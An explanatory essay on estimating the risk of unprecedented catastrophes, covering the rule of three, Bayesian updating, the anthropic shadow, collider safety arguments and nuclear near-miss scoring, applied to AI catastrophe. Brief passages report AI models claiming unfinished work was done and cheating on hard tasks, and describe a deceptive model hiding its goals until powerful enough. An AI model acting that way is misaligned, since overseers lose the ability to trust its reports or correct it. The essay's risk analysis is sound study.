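Hanley and Lippman-Hand published the rule in a medical journal in 1983, in a paper titled *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons in their 1995 paper, *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. Some surgeons were reporting no deaths, or even no complications, from keyhole operations.

Suppose every operation has the same chance *p* of a certain disaster. One operation avoids it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent operations all avoid it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The larger *p* is, the less likely a clean record becomes. The rule finds the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

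(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 clean operations the upper limit is therefore about 1 in 100. The approximation works well above 30 trials, and even with 20 it gives 15 per cent, compared with an exact answer of 14.

Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder. None of the series reported blood vessel damage that led to a patient losing a limb or dying. The upper limit on the risk of such damage ranged from 0.4% to 12% across the series, so they thought it was too early to recommend the technique based on a single study.

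The limit is a ceiling on the risk, not an estimate of it. A surgeon's limit falls from 12 per cent after 25 clean operations to 0.4 per cent after 750, even if the surgeon has become no safer. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, suggest 2/(5*n*) as a rough best estimate. They imagine a hospital that had 2 serious accidents in 500 insertions of feeding tubes, a rate of 0.4 per cent, then introduced an extra X-ray check and completed the next 125 without a serious accident. The rule of three gives a limit of 2.4 per cent, which can't show whether the check helped, while their formula gives 0.32 per cent, a slight improvement. They also warn that combining several upper limits gives a more pessimistic answer than the 95 per cent label suggests.

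That label means that if the risk were as high as the limit, there would be only a 5 per cent chance of a record without a catastrophe. It is easy to misread as a 5 per cent chance that the true risk exceeds the limit. The 5 per cent is a convention, and using 1 per cent instead gives a limit of about 4.6/*n*.

For the taxis, four million trips give a limit of about 1 in 1.3 million per trip. The limit is not very reassuring, because the fleet may make another four million trips next year. If the accident rate were at the limit, those trips would produce three such accidents on average, with a 95 per cent chance of at least one. Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005) explain the rule by saying that even if none of *n* patients had a bad reaction, three among another *n* would be quite possible.

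### What counts as a trial?

Even this weak limit depends on assumptions that may not hold for the taxis. Every trip must carry the same risk, and the trips must be independent. But all the cars run the same software, so a thousand trips on one quiet Sunday test it much less than a thousand trips in different conditions. The accident must also have been possible on every trip. If the fault can appear only when the city's mobile network fails, and the network has never failed, none of the four million trips tested for it. And if the company installs new software in January, the old record may be weak evidence about the new version.

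Mistaken assumptions matter most when a calculated risk is very small. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a tiny risk figure is suspect if the argument behind it has a larger chance of being wrong. Suppose an engineer calculates a risk of 1 in a million, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the engineer has misunderstood the system and the risk is really 1 in 100. That possibility alone adds a risk of 1 in 100,000, ten times the engineer's figure.

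It isn't obvious what to count as a trial for an AI catastrophe. An analyst might start with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and count four years. The shortcut 3/*n* is inaccurate with so few trials, but the exact equation gives an upper limit of 53 per cent a year. (The nine successful flights of the space shuttle Challenger were likewise consistent with a risk of up to 28 per cent per flight.) Counting conversations instead of years would give a tiny limit for each conversation. But if people used chatbots equally often every year, next year would have a quarter as many conversations as the past four years combined, and the limit for that year would again be 53 per cent. If use is growing, the limit is higher.

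Even if every assumption holds, four years without a catastrophe alone rule out almost none of the figures that people argue about, so 53 per cent should not be taken as an estimate of the danger.

### What people believed beforehand

The rule of three does not use anything people knew before the record began. Hanley and Lippman-Hand's example was a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give patients to make scans clearer. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients to receive the new one had such a reaction, so the rule gives an upper limit of 1.8 per cent, twelve times the old agent's rate. A radiologist might reasonably doubt that the new agent could be so much worse.

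Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, reworked the example using Bayesian statistics. This method starts with a *prior*, which describes what someone believes before seeing the data, and then uses the data to revise it. They supposed that a radiologist expected the new agent to be about as risky as the old one, and was 95 per cent sure that the risk was below 0.75 per cent. After 167 patients without a reaction, the radiologist should be 95 per cent sure that it is below 0.11 per cent. This limit is sixteen times lower than the one the rule gives for the same patients, because the radiologist also used the old agent's record.

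Statisticians have proposed several priors intended to represent having no opinion about the risk, but Winkler and colleagues found that they give very different answers when the count is zero. One common choice gives a limit of 1.8 per cent for the contrast agent, while others from the same family give limits as close to zero as one likes. These priors also treat the risk as equally likely to be above or below 50 per cent, which nobody would believe of a contrast agent.

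Assuming the worst can also mislead. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negative results. By the rule of three, the test's false-alarm rate could be as high as 3 in 13,000, and at that rate Casey had a less than 2 per cent chance of having the disorder. Smith and his colleagues instead combined the record with advice from medical experts and estimated the false-alarm rate at 1 in 14,000, which raised Casey's chance to about 5 per cent. The seemingly cautious figure had understated the danger to her. Engineers could make the same mistake with a monitoring system that had never reported a dangerous AI model. If they assumed the highest false-alarm rate its record allowed, they would be too ready to dismiss its first real warning.

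Radiologists can base their prior on the old contrast agent, but people who estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe have no such predecessor, and their priors can differ by a factor of thousands.

### How much should a quiet year change someone's mind?

Suppose someone finds two theories about an AI catastrophe equally credible. One puts the yearly risk at 1 per cent and the other at 0.01 per cent. To update on new evidence, they multiply the odds between the theories by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable the evidence is under one theory than under the other:

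new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A year without a catastrophe has a probability of 0.99 under the high-risk theory and 0.9999 under the other. The likelihood ratio is about 0.99, so the credibility of the high-risk theory falls only from 50 per cent to 49.8 per cent. Ten such years have probabilities of 0.99¹⁰ = 0.904 and 0.9999¹⁰ = 0.999, and the credibility of the high-risk theory falls to 47.5 per cent.

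The quiet decade is weak evidence for the lower risk, because a decade without a catastrophe was likely under both theories. Quiet years are much stronger evidence against a theory under which a catastrophe was likely every year. The table shows how credible different high-risk theories are now, if each was initially as credible as the theory that the risk is 0.01 per cent.

| Yearly risk under the high-risk theory | After 1 quiet year | After 10 | After 100 |
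|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49.8% | 47.5% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 47.4% | 25.9% | less than 0.01% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 0.1% | practically zero |

For the first pair of theories, the average yearly risk falls from 0.505 per cent to 0.480 per cent after ten years without a catastrophe. The legislator considering a safety law needed a risk above 1 in 500, or 0.2 per cent, to justify the law's cost. If both the cost and the risk are yearly, the law is worth having before and after those ten years, and would remain so until about 145 years had passed without a catastrophe.

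All these figures assume that the catastrophe could have happened in every year counted. Before any AI system could help design a dangerous virus, a year without an AI-designed pandemic had a probability of 1 under both theories. The likelihood ratio was therefore also 1, so decades of such years are not evidence that AI is safe.

People disagree about when exposure to each danger began, and exposure to a permanent loss of control may not have begun at all. The calculation can include this doubt. If someone thinks it equally likely that real exposure lasted all ten years or never occurred during them, the credibility of the 1 per cent theory falls to 48.8 per cent instead of 47.5 per cent.

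The common claim that an empty record carries no information is exactly right when the likelihood ratio is 1, as it is without exposure. The record carries a little information if exposure was short or if the risk was small under every theory, and it can carry a great deal after very long exposure.

The physicists who assessed the Brookhaven collider had that kind of record, because cosmic rays have been striking the Moon for billions of years. One group, as Kent describes it, reasoned that if the collider were almost certain to cause a disaster, cosmic rays should already have produced at least 10,000 of the dangerous particles on the Moon. The Moon's chance of surviving would then have been roughly e^(−10,000), which is effectively zero. Since the Moon has survived, the collider could not have been almost certain to cause a disaster.

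But the Moon's survival is much weaker evidence against a small risk. If the collider had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, the expected number of dangerous particles on the Moon could be as low as one, and the Moon would have a 37 per cent chance of escaping by luck. On these figures, billions of years without a disaster can't exclude a risk that would be unacceptable for the whole Earth. The Earth's survival is harder to use as evidence, because nobody would have been left to record its destruction.

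### When the risk is rising

The analysis so far assumes that the yearly risk stays the same, which is doubtful for a technology that changes as fast as AI. If the expected number of catastrophes instead doubles every year, next year's expected number is about equal to the total for all past years, just as 16 is about equal to 1 + 2 + 4 + 8. By the rule of three, an empty record is compatible with up to three expected catastrophes in the past. It is therefore also compatible with up to three expected catastrophes next year, and three would mean a 95 per cent chance of at least one.

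The same calculation works for other patterns.

| How the yearly risk changes | Upper limit on next year's chance after ten empty years |
|---|---|
| Halves every year | 0.15% |
| Falls by a fifth every year | 7% |
| Stays the same | 26% |
| Rises by half every year | 78% |
| Doubles every year | 95% |

These figures are again upper limits, and a doubling risk may have started so low that it is still negligible. But it can also grow from negligible to very large without a catastrophe appearing in the record. Suppose the risk is 0.01 per cent in the first year and doubles each year. The chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe is about 90 per cent, so an empty record would be unsurprising. Over the next four years, the chance of a catastrophe would be 78 per cent. If the danger instead appears all at once, when a model first becomes able to do something, the earlier years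 involved no exposure and their record sets no limit on the risk.

There are good reasons to think the risk from AI is rising. People use AI systems more often and leave them to work alone for longer, which increases exposure. The systems can also do more, which may increase the potential harm from a given amount of use.

But safeguards and experience can reduce risk faster than growing use increases it. They did in aviation, and they may be doing so for everyday AI incidents. If developers keep making models more reliable, and governments make dangerous materials harder to obtain, the chance of a catastrophe could fall even as models become more capable. However, investigators made flying safer by studying crashes, and nobody would be alive to study a catastrophe that caused human extinction.

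Developers can also learn from faults that have caused no disaster. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes experience with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which the company has since replaced. On large tasks they often skipped the difficult parts and reported the work as finished, and on very hard ones they often cheated without making this clear. Redwood Research saw about a 70 per cent chance that, within a year, new models would do this far less on tasks as hard for them as these were for the old ones. It thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on tasks whose results even experts struggle to check.

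The post also reports that models seem to be improving faster at making their work look good than at doing it well. If so, companies may be removing the faults that customers notice while less visible ones grow. The overall risk could then rise or fall while the number of recorded catastrophes stayed at zero. Someone who finds the past four years reassuring therefore needs separate evidence that the risk has not been growing, and someone who assumes that it doubles every year also needs evidence for that.

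### Can evidence settle the dispute at all?

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that more years without a catastrophe will never lead the two sides to agree. It calls a probability *canonical* if every reasonable scientific framework gives about the same figure from the available evidence. The chance of a giant asteroid hitting the Earth is canonical because astronomers keep measuring orbits and everyone has to take account of the results. According to the essay, the chance of an AI catastrophe isn't canonical, because theories that predict disaster and theories that predict safety both fit the uneventful years so far. The likelihood ratio between them stays close to 1, so people keep the opinions they started with. The essay calls this *evidential screening*.

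Averaging over many theories doesn't produce agreement if people weight the theories differently. Suppose a group of high-risk theories puts the chance of catastrophe at 50 per cent and a group of low-risk theories puts it at 1 per cent. Ann gives the first group 99 per cent of her confidence, and Ben gives it 1 per cent of his. Ann's average is 49.5 per cent and Ben's is 1.5 per cent. If all the evidence they see is equally likely under both groups of theories, these figures never change. Even if the evidence were only 0.9 times as likely under the high-risk theories as under the low-risk ones, Ann's figure would stay above 49 per cent.

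New evidence can make people disagree more. The essay imagines a new AI model that finds many unknown security flaws in software. Someone who thinks like Yudkowsky might conclude that AI is getting out of control and raise their estimate of the risk. Someone else might lower theirs because they see a warning that will prompt governments to regulate in time. If most new evidence has this effect, the two may never agree.

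The essay also makes a separate argument about definitions. Many definitions of existential risk, including Bostrom's, include a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Nobody can confirm in a limited time that a loss is permanent, because recovery might still come, so two people who draw the line in different places are estimating the chances of different events. This is a good reason to estimate the chance of something observable, such as a given number of deaths by a given date, but it is not an objection to existing estimates of that kind.

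### Theories that have something to lose

The mathematics of evidential screening is less damaging than it looks. The essay's main theorem assumes that rival theories fit the evidence almost equally well, and shows how far apart people's views can then remain. It does not establish that the theories people actually hold about AI fit the evidence almost equally well.

A reader raised a related objection in a comment on *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*. Arguments about AI catastrophe rely on claims about algorithms, economics and politics, and everyday evidence bears on all of these, so the reader thought an ideal reasoner could settle the question from what is already known. The author replied that each side can adjust its theory to fit everything observed so far, and the two theories will then differ only about the catastrophe.

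The reply is correct, but it also applies to asteroids. Anyone can invent a theory of gravity that matches every past observation but predicts different orbits from next week on, and no existing measurement can rule it out. Astronomers dismiss such a theory because they have no reason to believe it. They agree about asteroids because they share a well-tested account of how orbits work. AI researchers share no account that is as well tested, so they disagree more, but they could develop a better one than they have now.

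A theory that predicted an early catastrophe has also lost support. Suppose that at the start of 2023 someone saw a 50 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe within ten years, spread evenly at 5 percentage points a year. Four years without a catastrophe eliminate 20 points, leaving 30 for a catastrophe in the remaining six years and 50 for none. The chance of a catastrophe in those six years is now 30/80, or 37.5 per cent, and the chance for the fifth year has risen from 5 per cent to 5/80, or 6.25 per cent. This person should worry less about the ten-year period than they did in 2023, but slightly more about the coming year. They could keep their ten-year estimate at 50 per cent by postponing the whole forecast by four years, but then they would have to explain why they no longer held the original theory.

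Theories can also differ about what happens on the way to a catastrophe, so evidence can favour one over another before any catastrophe occurs. The essay recommends looking for *precursors*, smaller events that must come first, and getting both sides to agree beforehand what each event would mean. Its example is an AI system illegally acquiring $100 million of computing resources. Suppose one theory gives this an 80 per cent chance of happening within five years, another gives it 20 per cent, and both start out equally credible. If the five years pass without it, the likelihood ratio is 0.2/0.8, and the credibility of the first theory drops from 50 to 20 per cent. If it happens, the credibility of the first theory rises to 80 per cent.

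To be consistent, anyone who would take an incident as evidence of danger must take its absence as at least slight evidence of safety. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith noticed that many people became much more worried about AI when an impressive new model such as GPT-4 came out. He argued that someone who reasons well shouldn't be able to predict that this will happen to them, because if they expect to be more worried later, they already have grounds to be more worried now. Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of an alarming incident this year, which would raise their estimate to 30 per cent. If the incident doesn't happen, they have to lower their estimate to about 7.8 per cent, so that the two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, average 10 per cent.

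A record without a catastrophe cannot test some theories of AI risk. An AI system that secretly pursued its own goals might behave well until it was powerful enough to stop hiding them. Redwood Research points out that such a system would have a reason to look as good as possible when people use it. A deceptive model and a safe one would then behave equally well in public, so no number of years without a catastrophe would distinguish them. Researchers have to look for other evidence, for instance by giving the model a seemingly unobserved chance to misbehave or by examining its internal workings.

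Such research produces figures that others can check, such as how often a safety technique fails. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* calls these *proximate* estimates and contrasts them with the *ultimate* estimate, the chance of extinction. It objects to turning laboratory findings into a claim such as "15% chance of extinction", because doing so requires a series of judgements about unprecedented events. Two researchers can agree that a technique fails in one test out of twenty and still disagree about whether such a failure would ever lead to a catastrophe.

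## Whether survivors can learn from having survived

The Moon's survival is evidence about the safety of colliders, but what people can learn from their own survival is less clear. A surgeon can count the patients who die, but nobody would be left to record human extinction. Anyone who checks will find that extinction hasn't happened, whether the risk was large or tiny. Some philosophers conclude that humanity's long survival is no evidence of safety, while others treat it as ordinary evidence.

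### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, gave that name to the part of the possible past that no observer could discover. They thought it makes people underestimate the risk of the worst disasters, and used a simple model to explain why. Suppose that over some period a supervolcano erupts with probability *P*, and that an eruption kills everyone with probability *Q*. (Ćirković and colleagues define *Q* the other way round, as the chance of survival.)

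Imagine 1,000 planets like the Earth, with *P* at 0.5 and *Q* at 0.9. Volcanoes erupt on 500 of them and kill everyone on 450, which leaves 50 planets whose people lived through an eruption. Another 500 had no eruption. Of the 550 planets with survivors, only 50, or about 9 per cent, have an eruption in their past:

share of survivors with an eruption in their past = *P*(1 − *Q*) / (1 − *PQ*)

Survivors who took 9 per cent as the chance of an eruption would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. The size of the error depends on how often an eruption kills everyone.

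| Chance that an eruption kills everyone | Survivors with an eruption in their past, if the true chance is 50% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 1% | 49.7% |
| 10% | 47.4% |
| 50% | 33.3% |
| 90% | 9.1% |
| 100% | 0% |

The effect is negligible for catastrophes that most people would survive. A pandemic that killed a billion people would leave more than seven billion to record it, so a lack of survivors couldn't explain its absence from the record. The same is true of any AI disaster near California's threshold of 50 deaths.

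Ćirković and colleagues wrote that people should have no confidence in "historically based probability estimates" for disasters that leave nobody alive. They expected the problem to affect hazards that scientists study mainly through traces on Earth, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. For example, nobody could find a recent crater from an asteroid 100 kilometres wide, because the impact would have prevented anyone from being here to look. They thought the scarcity of large, young craters might be a sign of this effect, although large asteroids may simply be rare.

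### Why survival may still be evidence

The philosopher Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but denies that survivors should raise their estimates because of it. Survivors are also more likely to be alive if eruptions are rare, and he argues that this exactly cancels the bias.

Suppose survivors know that an eruption has a nine in ten chance of killing everyone. They look back over 11 periods, find one eruption, and compare two theories about how often eruptions happen.

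| | Chance of eruption 1 in 2 per period | Chance of eruption 1 in 11 per period |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that anyone survives all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% |
| Chance that survivors then find exactly one eruption | 39% | 10% |
| Chance of both | 0.054% | 3.9% |

The first row favours rare eruptions by about 280 to 1. The second row favours frequent eruptions by about 4 to 1, which is the anthropic shadow. Together they favour rare eruptions by 72 to 1. Someone who ignored the deaths and counted one eruption in 11 periods would get the same ratio. Once the survivors know that there was one eruption, their chance of living through it was 10 per cent under either theory, so their survival is no further evidence for either. Thomas thinks believers in the shadow look only at the second row, which he compares to judging a medical test result without asking how common the disease is.

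Thomas also imagines Jill, who lives on a Mars with no risk of extinction and studies the Earth. She would have existed whatever happened on Earth, so she can treat its history as ordinary data. If she and Jack, a human, share everything they know, they differ only in that he is Jack and she is Jill. Thomas sees no reason why that should affect what either believes about volcanoes.

*Against Anthropic Shadow*, an earlier essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar case with Russian roulette. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and another fires once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger, survives and has to play again with either gun. Players who keep the same gun survive both rounds about half the time, and those who switch survive both about once in 1,000 times. The player therefore has a reason to keep the first gun, which would not be true if survival carried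 no information.

### Which assumptions about observers matter

The shadow returns if people treat their own existence as certain under every theory. That assumption removes the first row of the table and leaves the 4 to 1 odds in favour of frequent eruptions. It also removes the roulette player's reason to keep the gun, which is good grounds for rejecting the assumption.

Another argument for the shadow assumes that there are many inhabited planets. Out of a million planets like the Earth, about 1,400 would still have people after 11 periods even if eruptions were frequent, so the survival of people somewhere is no evidence about the rate. The Earth's survival is still evidence, unless people reason as if they were bound to find themselves on one of the planets where people survived.

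Whether survivors should reason that way depends on the set of observers they could have been. Philosophers also call this set a reference class, although it contains observers rather than past events. *Against Anthropic Shadow* finds that the shadow appears only if the class is limited to observers at the same stage of their planet's history. Nobody has a good way to define "the same stage" for aliens.

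If the reference class includes everyone who ever lives, survival counts as evidence again, but the *doomsday argument* also applies. According to this argument, humanity will probably end fairly soon, because otherwise people alive today would be surprisingly early among all humans. That would raise estimates of extinction risk for a reason unrelated to missing eruptions. A rival principle, the *self-indication assumption*, treats worlds with more observers as more likely and produces neither the anthropic shadow nor the doomsday argument.

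Thomas argues that people who know the odds of a coin landing heads or a volcano erupting should use them, without first deciding what they would believe if they had no idea who they were. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026), which is about life elsewhere in the universe, likewise starts from all the evidence a reasoner has, including memories. Thomas's position seems stronger, because the anthropic shadow depends on either a rule that leads to bad bets at roulette or a reference class chosen to produce the shadow.

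### Evidence from the Moon and dead stars

Physicists can avoid most of this dispute by studying places whose destruction would not have killed anyone on Earth. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues did this for the Brookhaven collider in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. The collider was expected to produce about 200 billion collisions between gold nuclei in ten years. The main fear was that it would create a *strangelet*, a hypothetical lump of strange matter that could convert the ordinary matter around it into more strange matter. Cosmic rays have caused about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei on the Moon's surface. If one of those collisions had made a dangerous strangelet that came to rest there, the Moon would have turned into strange matter.

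But a strangelet made by a cosmic ray would be moving fast. Kent pointed out in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* that it might break up before it stopped, while one made in the collider might not. The second group of physicists therefore allowed for the possibility that no strangelet had ever survived on the Moon, and based their limit on the rate at which stars explode instead. Jaffe and colleagues noted that this limit also fails if strangelets decay too quickly to reach a star but slowly enough to do harm on Earth. They found such assumptions implausible and relied mainly on theory.

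It is easy to mistake upper limits like these for estimates. The second group took its limit of 2 in 100 million over ten years to mean that the collider would be safe for 500 million years. But if the risk were at that limit, running the collider for that long would probably destroy the Earth. Kent proposed that anyone offered an upper limit as reassurance should ask whether they would go ahead if the risk were exactly that high.

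The same questions came up over the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated that cosmic rays had already produced collisions on Earth equivalent to about 100,000 LHC programmes, and noted that "the planet still exists". Ćirković and colleagues objected that this kind of argument ignores the anthropic shadow.

Ellis and colleagues had better evidence from distant stars. One worry was that the LHC might make tiny black holes that would sink into the Earth and grow. Cosmic rays could make such black holes too, and these might pass straight through the Earth, but white dwarfs, the dense remains of dead stars, would stop them. *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008) concludes that any black holes able to destroy the Earth quickly would have consumed white dwarfs that astronomers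 can still see after billions of years. People would have survived the loss of a distant white dwarf, so the anthropic shadow doesn't affect this evidence.

### A disaster nobody could see coming

Observing distant stars does not help estimate the risk of *vacuum decay*, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Nobody could see that it had destroyed another star until it reached Earth.

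Jaffe and colleagues relied on an argument by Piet Hut and Martin Rees, who estimated that about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions had taken place in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us. If none triggered vacuum decay, the chance that the Brookhaven collider would do so was at most about 2 × 10⁻³⁶. Ćirković and colleagues found no reassurance in this, because nobody could have observed any other outcome. Thomas's reasoning suggests that the absence of vacuum decay is good evidence that such collisions are safe. Even so, the chance of an error in Hut and Rees's argument is far greater than 2 × 10⁻³⁶. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 scientific papers if all received the scrutiny given to those in leading journals.

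In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) tried to put an upper limit on the risk of disasters such as vacuum decay without treating survival as evidence. The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which is fairly late for a habitable planet. If vacuum decay were common, few regions of space would last long enough for late planets to form, so most observers would live on planets that formed early. From the Earth's late formation, they concluded with 95 per cent confidence that such disasters strike a given region less than once every 2.5 billion years on average. At 99.9 per cent confidence, the limit was about one per billion years.

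The original paper applied the argument more widely. Kent replied in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* that the argument works only for disasters that also stop planets from forming. An asteroid can't destroy a planet that doesn't exist yet, so frequent impacts would not make early planets any more common among those with observers. The revised paper acknowledges Kent and uses the formation date only for vacuum decay. For strangelets and black holes, it relies on the survival of other planets and old stars.

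Thomas thinks the indirect method was unnecessary. He counts the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang as time without vacuum decay and gets a limit of one event per 4.5 billion years at the same 95 per cent level. The two methods rely on opposite views of the anthropic shadow, but their limits differ by less than a factor of two.

### How likely is extinction from natural causes?

Humanity's own age gives a limit on every natural danger at once, including dangers nobody has identified. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, started from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly chance of extinction is *μ*, then:

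chance of surviving *t* years ≈ e^(−*μt*)

If the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes were 1 in 14,000, humanity would have had only about a one in a million chance of lasting 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues are therefore almost certain that the risk is lower. They think it is probably below 1 in 87,000, which would have given humanity about a 1 in 10 chance of lasting this long. The second limit falls to 1 in 870,000 if the count starts two million years ago, when the genus *Homo* appeared.

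These limits assume that natural risks have not risen. If a risk varied in the past, the calculation gives a limit only for its average.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also checked whether the anthropic shadow could have misled them. They supposed that humans had to reach a further stage, such as language or science, before they could study their own past. In their simplest model, even if that stage normally takes far longer than 200,000 years, the stricter limit rises by a factor of only about 1.2 and the looser one by less than 2. If extinction were very likely each year, the few species that reached the stage before dying out would have done so unusually fast, and would have a short history. Humanity's long history is therefore still evidence against such a high risk.

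The check fails if reaching that stage always takes about 200,000 years, because every species able to ask the question would then find that it had a long history. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider this implausible. People in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools by 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe, so the timing doesn't seem fixed. Thomas argues that even a fixed delay would not matter, because surviving it is evidence that the risk is low.

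Evidence from other species also supports the limits. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and fossils suggest that a typical mammal species has a yearly extinction risk well below 1 in 87,000.

### Why new technologies are different

None of this limits the risk from dangers people created recently, such as nuclear weapons and AI, because humanity was not exposed to them for nearly all of its 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 to show how easily a new danger could exceed their limits. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the crisis at between one in three and even. If 1 in 1,000 nuclear wars led to extinction, the risk that year would have been at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their strictest limit.

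The limits are still useful for old dangers that technology has made worse. Anyone who claims that natural disease now has a yearly chance of more than 1 in 1,000 of wiping out humanity must also believe that modern conditions, such as air travel, have raised the old risk by a factor of at least 14. The limits can't be used this way for a virus designed with the help of AI, because there is no earlier risk to compare it with.

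Colliders are unusual among new technologies because cosmic rays had been producing similar collisions for billions of years before anyone built one. Tegmark and Bostrom include attack by a hostile robot race from space among the dangers they consider, but exclude disasters that depend on human technology. The survival of other planets may be evidence against robots built by aliens, but not against dangers from AI systems that people build here. The relevant record for those systems covers only the few years in which capable ones have existed. Even if Thomas is right that survivors can learn from having survived, they can't yet learn much from such a short record.

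## Whether small incidents and near misses predict catastrophes

A catastrophe that has never happened leaves no record, but smaller failures that could lead to it might. A reactor core usually melts only after several failures in a row. If one of them happens and the others don't, engineers can work out how close the plant came to a meltdown. Such an event is a precursor, one step in a sequence that can end in catastrophe. Counting precursors falls between relying on recorded harms and asking experts for a probability. It is hard to tell which small events are precursors, and an old theory of workplace safety made this look easier than it is.

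### The accident pyramid

Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, proposed in 1931 that for every accident that caused a major injury, there were 29 that caused minor injuries and 300 that caused none. Safety managers drew this as a pyramid with the major injury at the top. Many of them assumed the ratio was fixed and concluded that a company could prevent deaths by reducing small accidents of any kind.

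Nobody can check Heinrich's figures, because the records behind them are lost. In 1969 Frank Bird studied about 1.75 million accidents reported by almost 300 companies and found different ratios, with 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 near misses for each serious injury. The ratios also depend on the type of accident. Falls from a roof kill far more often than cuts from a kitchen knife, and a company that prevents every cut has not reduced its risk of falls.

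In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured about 180. Managers had taken the refinery's low rate of personal injuries as a sign that it was safe. But that rate mostly reflected accidents such as slips and falls, which have different causes from explosions.

Heinrich's claim was narrower than his followers' because it covered only similar accidents to the same person. A stable ratio of minor to serious injuries is plausible within one type of accident, but the AI Incident Database mixes types that have almost nothing in common. If name-reading systems stopped mispronouncing graduates' names, the incident count would fall, but an engineered pandemic would be no less likely.

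### Scoring near misses at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) weighs each near miss by how close it came to disaster. It does this through its precursor programme, which it set up after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, when part of a reactor core melted. A review committee had recommended this kind of analysis in 1978.

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the method. Power companies must report certain failures, and a contractor reads 100 to 200 of these reports a year and discards about 85 per cent. For the rest, analysts use a computer model of the plant that includes the probability of each pump, valve or generator failing. They mark the parts that actually failed as failed, leave the other probabilities unchanged, and recalculate the probability of core damage.

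Suppose a storm cuts off a plant's outside power while one of its two backup generators is under repair. If the other generator has a 1 in 20 chance of failing, and the crew would then have a 1 in 25 chance of not restoring power in time, the event's score is:

1/20 × 1/25 = 1/500

When analysts find a broken part that had not been needed in an emergency, they calculate how much it raised the chance of core damage while it was broken. Such a fault generally counts as a precursor if the increase is at least 1 in a million, and as a *significant* precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

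| Event | Score |
|---|---|
| Browns Ferry, 1975: an engineer checking for air leaks with a candle starts a fire that disables safety systems | 4 in 10 |
| Davis-Besse, 1977: a relief valve on the reactor's cooling system sticks open | 1 in 1,000 |
| Rancho Seco, 1978: instruments fail and mislead the operators about the cooling water | 3 in 10 |
| Three Mile Island, April 1978: several steam valves stay open for about four minutes | 6 in 1,000 |
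| Davis-Besse, 2002: inspectors find damage to the lid of the reactor vessel, along with faults in the emergency cooling | 6 in 1,000 |

Adding up the scores gives the number of core-damage accidents to expect from a group of precursors. The NRC lists 24 significant precursors between January 1974 and January 1979, and their scores add up to about 0.9. The accident at Three Mile Island followed two months later. The NRC lists another 21 between that accident and 2024, with scores that add up to 0.11. No American power reactor has had a core-damage accident since Three Mile Island. The two groups are almost the same size, so a plain count would not have shown the eightfold fall in risk.

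One accident can't confirm a figure of 0.9, though. The Browns Ferry fire and the Rancho Seco failure account for more than three quarters of it, and the NRC scored all the earlier events in hindsight. The NRC also gave one of the lowest scores on the list to the event that most resembled the accident at Three Mile Island, which happened at Davis-Besse in 1977. A relief valve stuck open at both plants, and the operators at Three Mile Island failed to realise it.

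A few events still account for most of the risk. The *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) counts 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began. Two of them, both losses of outside power, make up about 65 per cent of the total risk. Without the other 72, the count would have been 97 per cent lower, but the risk would have been only about a third lower.

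### The shuttle's eroded seals

NASA also had precursors before it lost the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986, but its managers found them reassuring. The shuttle fleet had flown 24 times without losing a crew. By the rule of three, that record was consistent with a risk of up to about 12 per cent a flight.

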